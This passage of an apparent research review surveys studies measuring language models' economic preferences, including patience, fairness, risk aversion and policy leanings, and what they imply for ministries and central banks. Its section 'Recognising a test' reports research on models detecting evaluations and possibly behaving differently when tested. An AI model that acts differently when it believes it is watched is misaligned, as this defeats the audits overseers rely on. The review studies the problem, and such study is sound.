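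Larger models did better on these checks. Gemma 3 had a usable reservation wage almost every time, for a total of 1,080. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, had 134 because it accepted nearly every offer. The two Phi 4 versions with extra training in reasoning were less coherent than the ordinary Phi 4. Reasoning Plus produced 618 reservation wages, 273 of which could be matched to a discount factor. The ordinary version produced 1,029, of which 700 could be matched.

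The average discount factor was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. For nearly every model, estimates under the same description of the problem had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so a single experiment gives little information about a model's patience. The estimates also changed with the benefit and the average wage, although a stable preference should not depend on either.

Putting these discount factors into a cost-benefit analysis would be a serious mistake. The job-search prompt uses daily periods, so at a factor of 0.8, 100 euros due in a month would be worth about 12 cents now. A discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.9999. The researchers had expected impatience because they thought developers train models to satisfy users quickly and with few follow-up questions. A simpler reading is that the models used a rule of thumb, such as accepting anything a little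 better than average, instead of calculating lifetime income. Their reservation wages rose with the average offer and, for most models, with the benefit. The wages hardly changed with the chance of death, although a higher chance should make a worker less choosy.

### Commercial models, old and new

Earlier work on commercial models also found impatience. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a smaller reward in a month or a larger one later. GPT-3.5 took the earlier reward no matter how large the later one was. GPT-4 responded to the amounts but still discounted the future much more than people do. Asking it to explain its reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

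*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models of that generation. Unlike the Federal Reserve study, it required each model to pass a competence test before playing, such as calculating what both players would receive from a given offer. Six of the nine passed for the ultimatum game. They generally showed more guilt and less envy than people, so they made generous offers and accepted poor ones. Only three passed the test for choices over time, which required them to value money less the later it arrived. All three discounted future money more steeply than human subjects did.

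Newer models look more patient. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 commercial models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated every question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of them, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the choices. A second test put the model in charge of assigning tasks to four workers over 30 rounds. Giving the large tasks to the most productive workers raised the company's revenue, but it also made pay unequal. The prompt named revenue and equal pay as conflicting goals and said nothing about their weights. Results for six of the models were:

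| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Equality (0) to revenue (1) | Reliability of the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The task-assignment test is much closer to the ministry's problem than the dictator game is. The model has no stake in the outcome, and the goals conflict because equal pay cost the company roughly 30% of its revenue. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below 0.35, meaning they gave up most of that 30% for equality. Lack of skill doesn't explain the low scores, because nearly all the models did well when told to pursue only one of the goals. The scores can't be translated into ε, because total pay is the same under every assignment and the employer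 bears the whole cost of equality. The researchers treat the scores mainly as a way to rank models.

An average can also mislead. Claude 4.1 Opus had a mean score of 0.19, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. The model usually favoured equality and sometimes strongly favoured revenue, so a ministry that ran it only once could get either result.

The 16 models' implied interest rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. The sea wall's switching point of about 4.7% falls inside that range, so the choice of model could decide whether the wall looks worth building. But the longest delay in the test was five years, and the choice concerned one user's money. A model that chooses by comparing the options with what a savings account would earn is giving sound financial advice, and its answer may reflect what it has learned about interest rates more than any view about future generations.

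Some models react to unfairness in a way that the Fehr–Schmidt formula would not capture. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that, in games where a player could pay to punish an unequal split, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as a 15:15 split became 16:14 and then stayed high. The formula assumes that dislike of a gap grows in proportion to its size, so a single α fitted to large gaps would understate how such a model reacts to small ones.

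### What small open models can show about the others

Open models have advantages for this research. A central bank can keep an exact copy and rerun the test years later. It can also look inside the model, as Cook and her co-authors did when they tried to steer one. An institution that runs a small model on its own servers to protect confidential data can use results for that model directly.

Testing a small model does not reveal the leaning of a commercial one. Scout and Maverick come from the same developer and the same generation, yet as Player A one gave away 45% of the pot and the other 2%. Commercial models also change between versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards equal pay, while its successor leaned towards revenue and had double the implied interest rate. Only coherence seems to follow a pattern across models. Larger models made more consistent choices in the job-search task, and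 newer ones were generally more consistent about money over time in *EconEvals*. The leaning of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, may therefore be easier to measure, but finding its direction requires testing that model, and the newest models in *EconEvals* are already a year old.

Size and recency don't remove the doubt about whether a game predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) compared how models and people share out indivisible goods. The models tended to prefer stricter standards of fairness than people did, but they also behaved more selfishly. A test of only the principles a model endorses would have missed the selfishness.

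In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 15 standard preference tests and then had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games. A behavioural model fitted to one game did help predict play in the others, perhaps because all three games required trade-offs between several goals at once. Policy advice requires such trade-offs too, so a short battery of dictator games is a poor substitute for observing how a language model weighs actual policies.

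## Do the leanings appear when models judge economic policy?

The most direct test so far, *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025), replaces the pot of money with the outcomes of economic policies. It uses a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a package matters to the people judging it. Chupilkin described policies by seven outcomes: growth, unemployment, inflation, government debt, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm. Each outcome had two levels, which gave 128 combinations, and applying these to five policy scenarios produced 640 short descriptions, or vignettes. The prompt told the model to decide as the responsible minister or central bank governor and to score the policy from 0 to 100. Chupilkin ran every vignette 100 times.

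Because all the combinations appear, the average score with high unemployment minus the average score with low unemployment gives the effect of unemployment alone. Across the five scenarios, the effects included:

| Outcome at its high level instead of its low one | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −16 |
| Inequality | −14 |
| Government debt | −9 |
| Inflation | −7 |
| Growth | +3 |

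By these figures, a policy that kept unemployment low but left inflation and debt high would score about the same as one that did the reverse, since inflation and debt together are worth 16 points (7 + 9). A policy with low inequality and low growth would score 11 points higher than one with high inequality and high growth. The same leaning appeared in the draft on energy relief, where 100 million euros was given up for a more equal result.

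Inflation counted for more in the monetary policy scenario, as it should for a central bank governor, but unemployment and inequality still had strong effects. The effect of inequality is the bigger problem for a central bank. The Federal Reserve's mandate covers maximum employment and stable prices, so a model that marks down an interest rate decision because of inequality is applying a criterion outside the mandate Congress set.

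### How much weight the scores can bear

Each vignette states the policy's outcomes, which is an important strength of the experiment. The model does not have to forecast them, so a difference in scores is unlikely to come from conflicting forecasts of what the policy would do.

The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because they depend on the gap between the low and high level of each outcome. Suppose the gap were eight percentage points for unemployment and two for inflation. The score would then fall by 2 for each point of unemployment and by 3.5 for each point of inflation, so a point of inflation would matter more. The table therefore can't be used to determine λ, the weight on unemployment in a central bank's loss function.

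A similar objection applies to the small effect of growth. People value growth largely because it creates jobs, raises incomes and makes debt easier to carry. When a vignette holds unemployment, inequality and debt fixed, growth has fewer benefits left to add, so a thoughtful minister might also give it few extra points.

The two versions of the paper differ on growth. The figures above match the first version, which Chupilkin posted in July 2025 with the subtitle *AI Assumptions on Economic Policy*. Its abstract lists growth, inflation and debt as the weaker influences. The December 2025 revision, subtitled *How AI Evaluates Economic Policy?*, puts high growth first among the models' strong preferences, ahead of low unemployment and low inequality. The revised abstract covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and mentions new tests with varying numbers, but it does not explain the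 reversal. A different set of models or a wider range for growth could have caused it. In both versions, low unemployment and low inequality were strong preferences and inflation and debt were weaker influences, so those results deserve more trust than either result on growth.

The new tests also showed loss aversion, where a deterioration changed the score more than an improvement of the same size. A single weight per outcome can't describe that pattern. Loss aversion also makes the choice of baseline matter more, because a smaller energy payment counts as a loss compared with last year's scheme but as a gain compared with no relief at all.

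The prompt requires a decision, and scoring a package of good and bad outcomes means weighing them against each other. The experiment therefore shows which weights a model uses when the user gives none. The model may not apply those weights when asked for a neutral comparison, since several models in the dictator games were far less generous as advisers than as players. The models in the first version also date from 2024.

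Finally, the scores have no human benchmark. Most finance ministers would also lower a policy's score for high unemployment, perhaps by more than 16 points.

### Comparing models with economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) supplied such a benchmark, though for a different task. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. Gürdal and Torul collected 45,983 answers to 885 statements from 2011 to 2026 and put the same statements to 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered as "an expert academic economist" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave a reason in one or two sentences.

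The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time. They did worse on statements that divided the economists, where a ministry would most want advice.

Gürdal and Torul tested for a leaning by checking which economists each model agreed with on the same statement. They compared a market-oriented group from Chicago and the Hoover Institution with a group from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, whose members tend to see more room for government intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match an economist in the market-oriented group than one from neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match one in the interventionist group. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were almost equal, at 1.8 and 1.9. The figure was higher for the market-oriented group in 10 of the 15 models. These differences are small, but they are at odds with the title of Chupilkin's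 paper.

The models' written reasons leaned the opposite way. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists: Daron Acemoglu and Emmanuel Saez, who favour more intervention, and John Cochrane, who favours less. They then placed each model's reason on the five-point scale by measuring how closely it resembled five sample justifications. On the 346 statements on which the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane differed most, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu.

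The votes are better evidence than the reasons, because real economists cast the human votes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, wrote both the imitations and the sample justifications. Across all the statements, the models' average distance from Cochrane was 1.16, nearly the same as from Acemoglu (1.10) and Saez (1.12).

A slight market-oriented tilt in the votes is compatible with Chupilkin's results. Many of the Chicago statements are about a policy's effects, such as whether a tariff would raise prices, and evidence can in principle settle them. A model could agree with Cochrane about the effects of a tariff and still give a low score to any policy that raises unemployment. An institution that tested a model only on questions about effects would learn little about how much weight the model gives to different outcomes.

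Studies of political slant have mostly found a tilt to the left, although they cover much more than economics. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers more ambivalent, and readers then saw less slant.

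Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to policy work, because one of its four tests examined the viewpoints in recommendations that chatbots wrote for the United States. All four tests found mostly left-leaning content. The institute is a conservative think tank, but its finding agrees with that of the academic survey. Neither study isolates a value parameter. A recommendation to expand childcare, for example, might reflect a concern for equality or a belief that childcare raises employment. A left-right scale may also be the wrong measure for a finance ministry.

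Gürdal and Torul also found that the models agree with one another more than economists do. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. On the most contested statements, the figures were 61% and 31%. Part of the gap arises because the models almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists chose 13% of the time, and answers spread over fewer categories coincide more often. But the correlation between answers, which depends less on that habit, was also much higher for the models, at 0.65 compared with 0.37. Models from different developers agreed nearly as often as models from the same one. An economist who checks a draft with a second company's model therefore gets a much less independent opinion than a colleague would give.

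### Simulated rate-setting committees

Chupilkin's results suggest that a model in charge of interest rates would be dovish, keeping rates lower to protect jobs. Several groups have simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and their results show no obvious sign of a dovish leaning.

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) is the largest such exercise. Twelve copies of a language model, mainly GPT-4o, play the voting members. Each copy receives economic data from before the meeting and a persona based on the member's biography, speeches and known leanings. The simulated members discuss the economy, state the rate they favour, then vote on the chair's proposal. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate differed from the actual one by an average of 8.3 basis points (0.083 percentage points). The simulation matched the actual choice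 of a rise, a cut or no change 91% of the time.

The average miss ignores direction, so it can't show whether the errors lean one way, but it does limit how large an average lean could be. Even if every miss had been on the low side, the average dovish tilt would be 8.3 basis points, a third of the usual quarter-point move. Memory of past decisions probably explains little of the model's accuracy. The model could often recall those decisions when asked, but its average miss was 8.2 basis points before its training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 afterwards.

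In the September 2025 version of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair compared the simulated debate with a statistical model of voting that started from the same opinions. For the July 2025 meeting, the language models arrived at 4.42% and the statistical model at 4.38%. If the debate introduced any tilt, it was towards higher rates, but a gap of 0.04 points in one meeting is too small to mean much. The 2026 version includes another test that could have revealed a dovish leaning. When the president publicly demanded a particular rate, the simulated members moved their preferred rates by about a tenth of the change he asked for, whether he wanted a cut or a rise.

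Smaller studies have similar results. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, report 93.75% accuracy for the meetings of 2023 and 2024. The committee meets eight times a year, so this is one mistake in 16 meetings, too few to show whether the errors lean in one direction. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs*, tested 60 meetings by simulating a debate among seven members: two hawks, two doves and three neutrals. The debate predicted decisions more accurately than ordinary uses of a language model did.

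All three studies tried to predict a real committee, and the last one fixed the balance of opinion in advance. The personas in *FOMC In Silico* are just as explicit. The prompt for Kevin Warsh, for example, describes him as an inflation hawk who believes current conditions justify cuts. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four of the twelve personas with historical hawks changed the year-end interest rate by 168 basis points, about twenty times the average error in the backtest.

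So a model can apply someone else's priorities when a prompt describes them in detail, but an economist who asks for a view on interest rates usually supplies no persona. To find the model's own leaning, researchers would have to rerun the meetings with twelve members who have no assigned views and check whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

### Simulated households and coded text

A model can also distort a policy analysis through the evidence it produces, and this distortion may run in the opposite direction from its recommendations. For example, in a Bank of England study of simulated households, Anesti and colleagues matched personas to the 4,472 people who answered the Bank's survey in February 2023 and to 2,111 from the previous November. At the lowest temperature setting, the simulated households put current inflation in February at 10.8% on average, compared with 8.6% for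 the real households and an official figure of 9.2%. A temperature of 1.5 lowered the average to 9.4%, but mainly by adding odd answers, with some simulated households reporting falling prices during the inflation surge. At both settings, the correlation between the answers of simulated people and their real counterparts was close to zero.

The researchers then used Shapley values to work out which prices drove the answers. This method from game theory measures what each piece of information adds, averaged over the possible combinations of the other pieces. The table compares the results with a rough calculation of how much each group of prices added to actual inflation, found by multiplying the group's share of spending by its price rise.

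| Prices | Share of spending | Points added to actual inflation | Points added to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Energy | 4% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |

When the researchers varied one group of prices at a time, the model's answer rose with food prices about four times as fast as their share of spending warranted. The Bank estimates that real households also overreact to food prices, but by a factor of about two. For no apparent reason, the model's answer also didn't respond to inflation in "everything else" until it passed 2%.

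The simulated households' expectations matter more for monetary policy. They expected inflation of about 5.4% in five years' time, while real households expected 3.9%. A central bank that took the simulated figure for public opinion would conclude that people had lost faith in its 2% target and would see a stronger case for raising rates. The model's error is a factual one about inflation, not a preference for high rates. It would still make the advice more hawkish, while a leaning like the one Chupilkin measured would make it more dovish. The two could partly cancel out, and a reviewer who saw only a moderate recommendation would not detect either problem.

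The fault also distorts which age groups appear to suffer from inflation. Real people aged 55 to 64 perceived about five points more inflation than those under 25, but in the simulation the older group's perceived inflation was slightly lower than the younger group's.

Newer models did not solve the problem. When Anesti and her co-authors removed the price data from the prompt, average inflation perceptions were about three percentage points higher for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same official training cutoff. The researchers suspect that later training on human feedback exposed the models to news of the inflation surge. A ministry that updated its model would thus have seen an apparent shift in public opinion that came only from the change of model.

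Coding central bank texts as hawkish or dovish carries a similar risk. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite Hansen and Kazinnik (2023), in which GPT models classified the Federal Reserve's announcements accurately by human standards and did much better than older methods. But models can match human coders well on average and still differ from each other in ways that affect later results.

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) shows how large those differences can be. It estimates a policy rule, an equation for how a central bank's interest rate responds to economic conditions, separately for each language model that coded the text. The estimated response to inflation was 0.29 when Gemma did the coding and 0.53 with the larger of two Qwen models. The second estimate describes a central bank that reacts almost twice as strongly to inflation. However, both estimates have standard errors of about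 0.16, so chance could explain much of the gap. Without any language model's coding, the estimate was 0.28. The comparison shows that the choice of model can change a conclusion about monetary policy, but not that any of the models is hawkish or dovish.

### Summaries and the choice of evidence

All of these experiments end in a score, a vote, an interest rate or another number. The evidence that models favour jobs and equality comes mainly from asking them to judge a policy. None of the experiments tests which findings a model keeps when it summarises a long evaluation, or which studies it picks from a large set. Yet central banks use language models far more for summarising than for ranking options.

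A few findings bear indirectly on how models select evidence. In the Chicago data, 13 of the 15 models were significantly more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with another economist on the same statement, by between 0.7 and 3 percentage points. All 15 agreed with American economists more often than European ones. Gürdal and Torul also cite research by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), who found that models' ratings of economics papers favoured authors at prestigious institutions, much as human ratings do. A model that searched for studies of energy relief might therefore return too many by famous Americans. This bias towards prestige would be a normative leaning only if prestigious economists weighed equality or growth differently from other economists.

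In the same study, a model's vote could lean slightly towards the market while its one-sentence reason leaned towards intervention. A test of recommendations may therefore not predict the slant of the accompanying text.

Researchers could test summaries with an adapted conjoint design. They could write a policy evaluation with equally strong findings on hardship and on incentives, vary the order and the policy, and count how often each finding appears in the summary. The result would also help them judge the neutrality instruction that Westwood and his colleagues tried. That instruction made the models' answers more ambivalent, but an ambivalent answer can still draw on five studies about hardship and only one about incentives.

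## Are the leanings stable enough to measure?

Every estimate so far comes from a particular prompt. If a small change to the prompt changes the answer, the estimate may reflect the test rather than the model. A ministry then couldn't correct for the model's leaning, because the answers would vary unpredictably with the prompt.

### The case against measuring preferences

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of what researchers report as a model's cultural values comes from the questionnaire's design. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0, the least random setting.

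The models answered 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The questions stayed the same, but the answers were listed either from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the model replied with either a number or the full text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the list could therefore shift the average answer by more than a typical difference in opinion between countries.

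In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, and the models judged 600 pairs of them. The researchers varied the rating scale, the model's role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) and whether it had to give a reason first. Asking for a reason had the largest effect, which was strongest for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, a trait close to the patience that economists want to measure. Reversing a list of answers is a cleaner test of stability, because some of these changes could reasonably alter a judgment. A career coach, for example, might reasonably judge a letter differently from a hiring manager.

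Khan and her co-authors also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, the model favoured some of the 11 countries. When the scale included a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

Khan and colleagues treat the forced preference as a product of the test. But someone who is nearly indifferent will also say "no preference" when allowed to, and may still lean the same way whenever they have to choose. The right format depends on the use. An economist who asks a model whether to recommend the energy tax cut or the targeted payment is forcing a choice, so a forced-choice test is the relevant one. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in specific circumstances and that their results do not make such surveys invalid in principle.

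### How a score becomes a choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for such stability in choices between financial portfolios. They tested seven open-weight models and five commercial ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios and asked the model to reply with only A or B, a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step).

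Before producing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which makes each token's probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is its logit and τ (tau) is the temperature. If A and B are the only possible answers, the formula becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

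This formula has the same form as the random-utility model that Cook and her co-authors fitted to offers in the dictator game. In the version that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s, a person gives each option a utility plus a random shock, which stands for everything the researcher cannot observe, and picks the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The formula above then gives the exact chance that A has the higher total, with logits as utilities and temperature as the size of the shocks. As the temperature approaches zero, the shocks vanish and the option with the highest logit is always chosen.

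McFadden had to infer utilities from people's choices, but researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly. For the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster asked each question used to estimate risk aversion 20 times and inferred the logits from the share of answers that were A.

Softmax turns any scores into probabilities, including a language model's scores for the next word of a recipe, so the match between the formulas does not show that the model has preferences. Researchers have to test whether the logits behave like utilities.

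To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

and that the logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in their values. Beta (β) measures risk aversion. Kappa (κ) measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice.

Suppose a safer portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The terms in brackets are 125 and 1,369, so the logit gap in favour of the safer portfolio is κ × (1,244β − 7). It is zero at β = 0.0056, which is the switching point. The published estimates for four of the open-weight models imply the following choices at a temperature of 1:

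| Model | β | κ | Logit gap | Chance of choosing the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.17 | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | −2.14 | 10% |

Llama's β indicates more risk aversion than Gemma 2's, but its κ is so small that it chooses almost at random. A validator who reported only β would overstate how strongly Llama leans in practice. Temperature also affects how strong a leaning looks. Without changing the logits, halving the temperature raises Gemma 2's chance of choosing the safer portfolio from 67% to 80%, and at zero Gemma 2 would choose it every time.

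The table leaves out the effect of listing order. On average, Gemma 2 adds about 0.72 to the logit of whichever portfolio comes first. With that addition, it would choose the safer portfolio 80% of the time when it is listed first and just under half the time when it is listed second.

### Six checks on consistency

Buchanan and Foster ran six checks that a chooser with stable preferences should pass. A score of 1 is perfect. For the checks on rankings and odds, they also showed the options with the labels swapped and averaged out the effect of position.

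| Check | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with the permitted labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
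| Reflexivity | Chooses evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models' rankings are orderly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and every other model scored at least 0.95. Monotonicity is an easy check, though, because one portfolio is better on both counts and choosing it requires no value judgement. Passing is better evidence that the models understood the question than that they have a settled attitude to risk.

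The strength of preference was much less stable. Nine models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means they nearly always picked the same label when the two portfolios were identical. On the last check, a score of 0.5 for one question means the irrelevant third option changed the odds between the other two threefold. GPT-4o averaged 0.30, which corresponds to more than a fivefold change. Policy papers often include a weak option for completeness, and these results suggest that it could affect how firmly a model backs one of the serious options. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both checks, but partly because its preferences are weak. Both scores depend on differences between logits, which stay small when a model barely responds to the options.

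The order of the options can change which portfolio a model chooses, even when the portfolios differ. In a test reported in their appendix, Buchanan and Foster swapped the order for the seven open-weight models and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the estimated values were equal. These results contradict their main text, which says that position matters only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence.

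The order of the options thus decides the model's choice when it scores them as nearly equal. Picking the wrong one loses little by the model's own estimated values, but the two may be far apart by the minister's values. If they are energy policies, the order in which the economist pasted them could settle the recommendation.

### How risk averse, and in which wording?

All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk averse, but the estimates differed almost fourfold. Suppose a portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and the standard deviation rises to 35%. For Qwen3 8B, the least risk-averse model, the return would have to rise to about 11.1% to compensate. For Ministral, the most risk averse, it would have to rise to about 15.2%. GPT-4o was the most risk averse of the commercial models, with a β of 0.007, while GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite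 each had a β of about 0.004.

The estimation method seems sound, because it recovered the right value when Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model towards a known level of risk aversion. However, the estimates depend on the prompt. They repeated the test on the open-weight models with a compact prompt that gave the same numbers in fewer words. Gemma 4's β barely moved. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which would cut its chance of choosing the safer portfolio in the example from 67% to 45%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk.

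The published standard errors do not capture this sensitivity to wording. Ministral's was 0.0003, but the change of wording moved the estimate by more than twenty times as much. A standard error describes how precisely the formula fits the answers to one prompt, so an institution that quoted it as the uncertainty about the model would greatly understate that uncertainty. The wording also changed how the models compared, with Ministral moving from the most risk averse of the seven open-weight models under the original wording to the middle under the compact one.

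### Reciting a familiar experiment

Models have probably been trained on the large published literature about the dictator and ultimatum games. A model could therefore reproduce the usual human result without weighing the payoffs, as Phi 4's reference to "commonly accepted" offers suggested.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer became a mistake. In the ultimatum game, people often refuse offers below about a third of the pot, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. In the altered version, the pot was 100 points and a responder who refused got 40, so a player who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40. Twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, received offers between 10 and 50.

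Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, switched from refusing to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This fits the human habit, but it left the model 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing would have. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Recitation was therefore clear in only one model, and failure to respond sensibly to the payoffs was more common. Either fault would invalidate a fairness parameter estimated from the ordinary game.

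Qwen3-32B also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation always gave the higher payoff. It cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in the final round in 32% of games. Textbook players defect in the last round because they no longer risk retaliation, but in this version defecting gained nothing.

Asking a model whether it recognises the experiment is not a useful safeguard. In Bin Tareaf's data, a model's ability to name a game did not predict any of its behaviour. A model is less likely to recognise an energy costing with invented figures than a famous game, though it may still repeat what most commentators say about targeted payments.

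### Giving the approved answer

People often adjust their survey answers towards what others will approve of, and models do something similar. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models invented personas with known personality profiles. On ordinary rating scales, the answers shifted strongly towards the socially desirable end. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements. Policy statements are hard to match in this way, because "protects vulnerable households" will nearly always sound better than "raises total income".

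Researchers use vignettes with people partly to avoid socially approved answers, since the many details hide what the study is about. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that vignettes don't have this effect on models trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, respondents acted as landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Human respondents rated trans applicants about 0.2 points lower than other men, while four of the six instruction-trained models rated trans women higher than those men. But the models still gave stereotyped answers on tests that mentioned group identity less directly. Weeber and her co-authors suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approved answers learned in later training, but they did not examine the training or the models' internals.

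Chupilkin's study of economic policies also used vignettes, so part of the 14-point penalty for high inequality could be a reaction to the word "inequality". The penalty would still be relevant to ministry papers, which use the word too, but it would be misleading for tasks that don't. A model might penalise a policy described as raising inequality but not react to a costing table from which the same increase could be calculated.

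### Recognising a test

A model may also answer differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use and asked them to identify the tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models also differ between the two kinds of prompt. An economic game with a "Player A" and a fixed pot of points is presumably easy to recognise as a test.

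The evidence is mixed on whether models answer differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied the behavioural change in depth in just one model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour, but it still calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

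Li and colleagues cite several other experiments that did find an effect. When researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signal for being tested, its safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments did not examine economics, but an audit that the model can recognise as a test could likewise measure a different leaning from the one in daily use.

### One token or a long answer

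Buchanan and Foster's main test measures what a model chooses before it writes any reasoning. But an economist usually receives a page of argument, and many current models reason at length before they answer. The researchers repeated the test with four small open models, telling them to explain their reasoning first. All four stayed risk averse. Beta fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B.

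The effect of position persisted when the models were told to reason. For Llama, being listed first was equivalent to 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 points with it. These are small models instructed to reason, so the result may not hold for larger models trained to do so. Bin Tareaf's small models were also sensitive to this instruction. Telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

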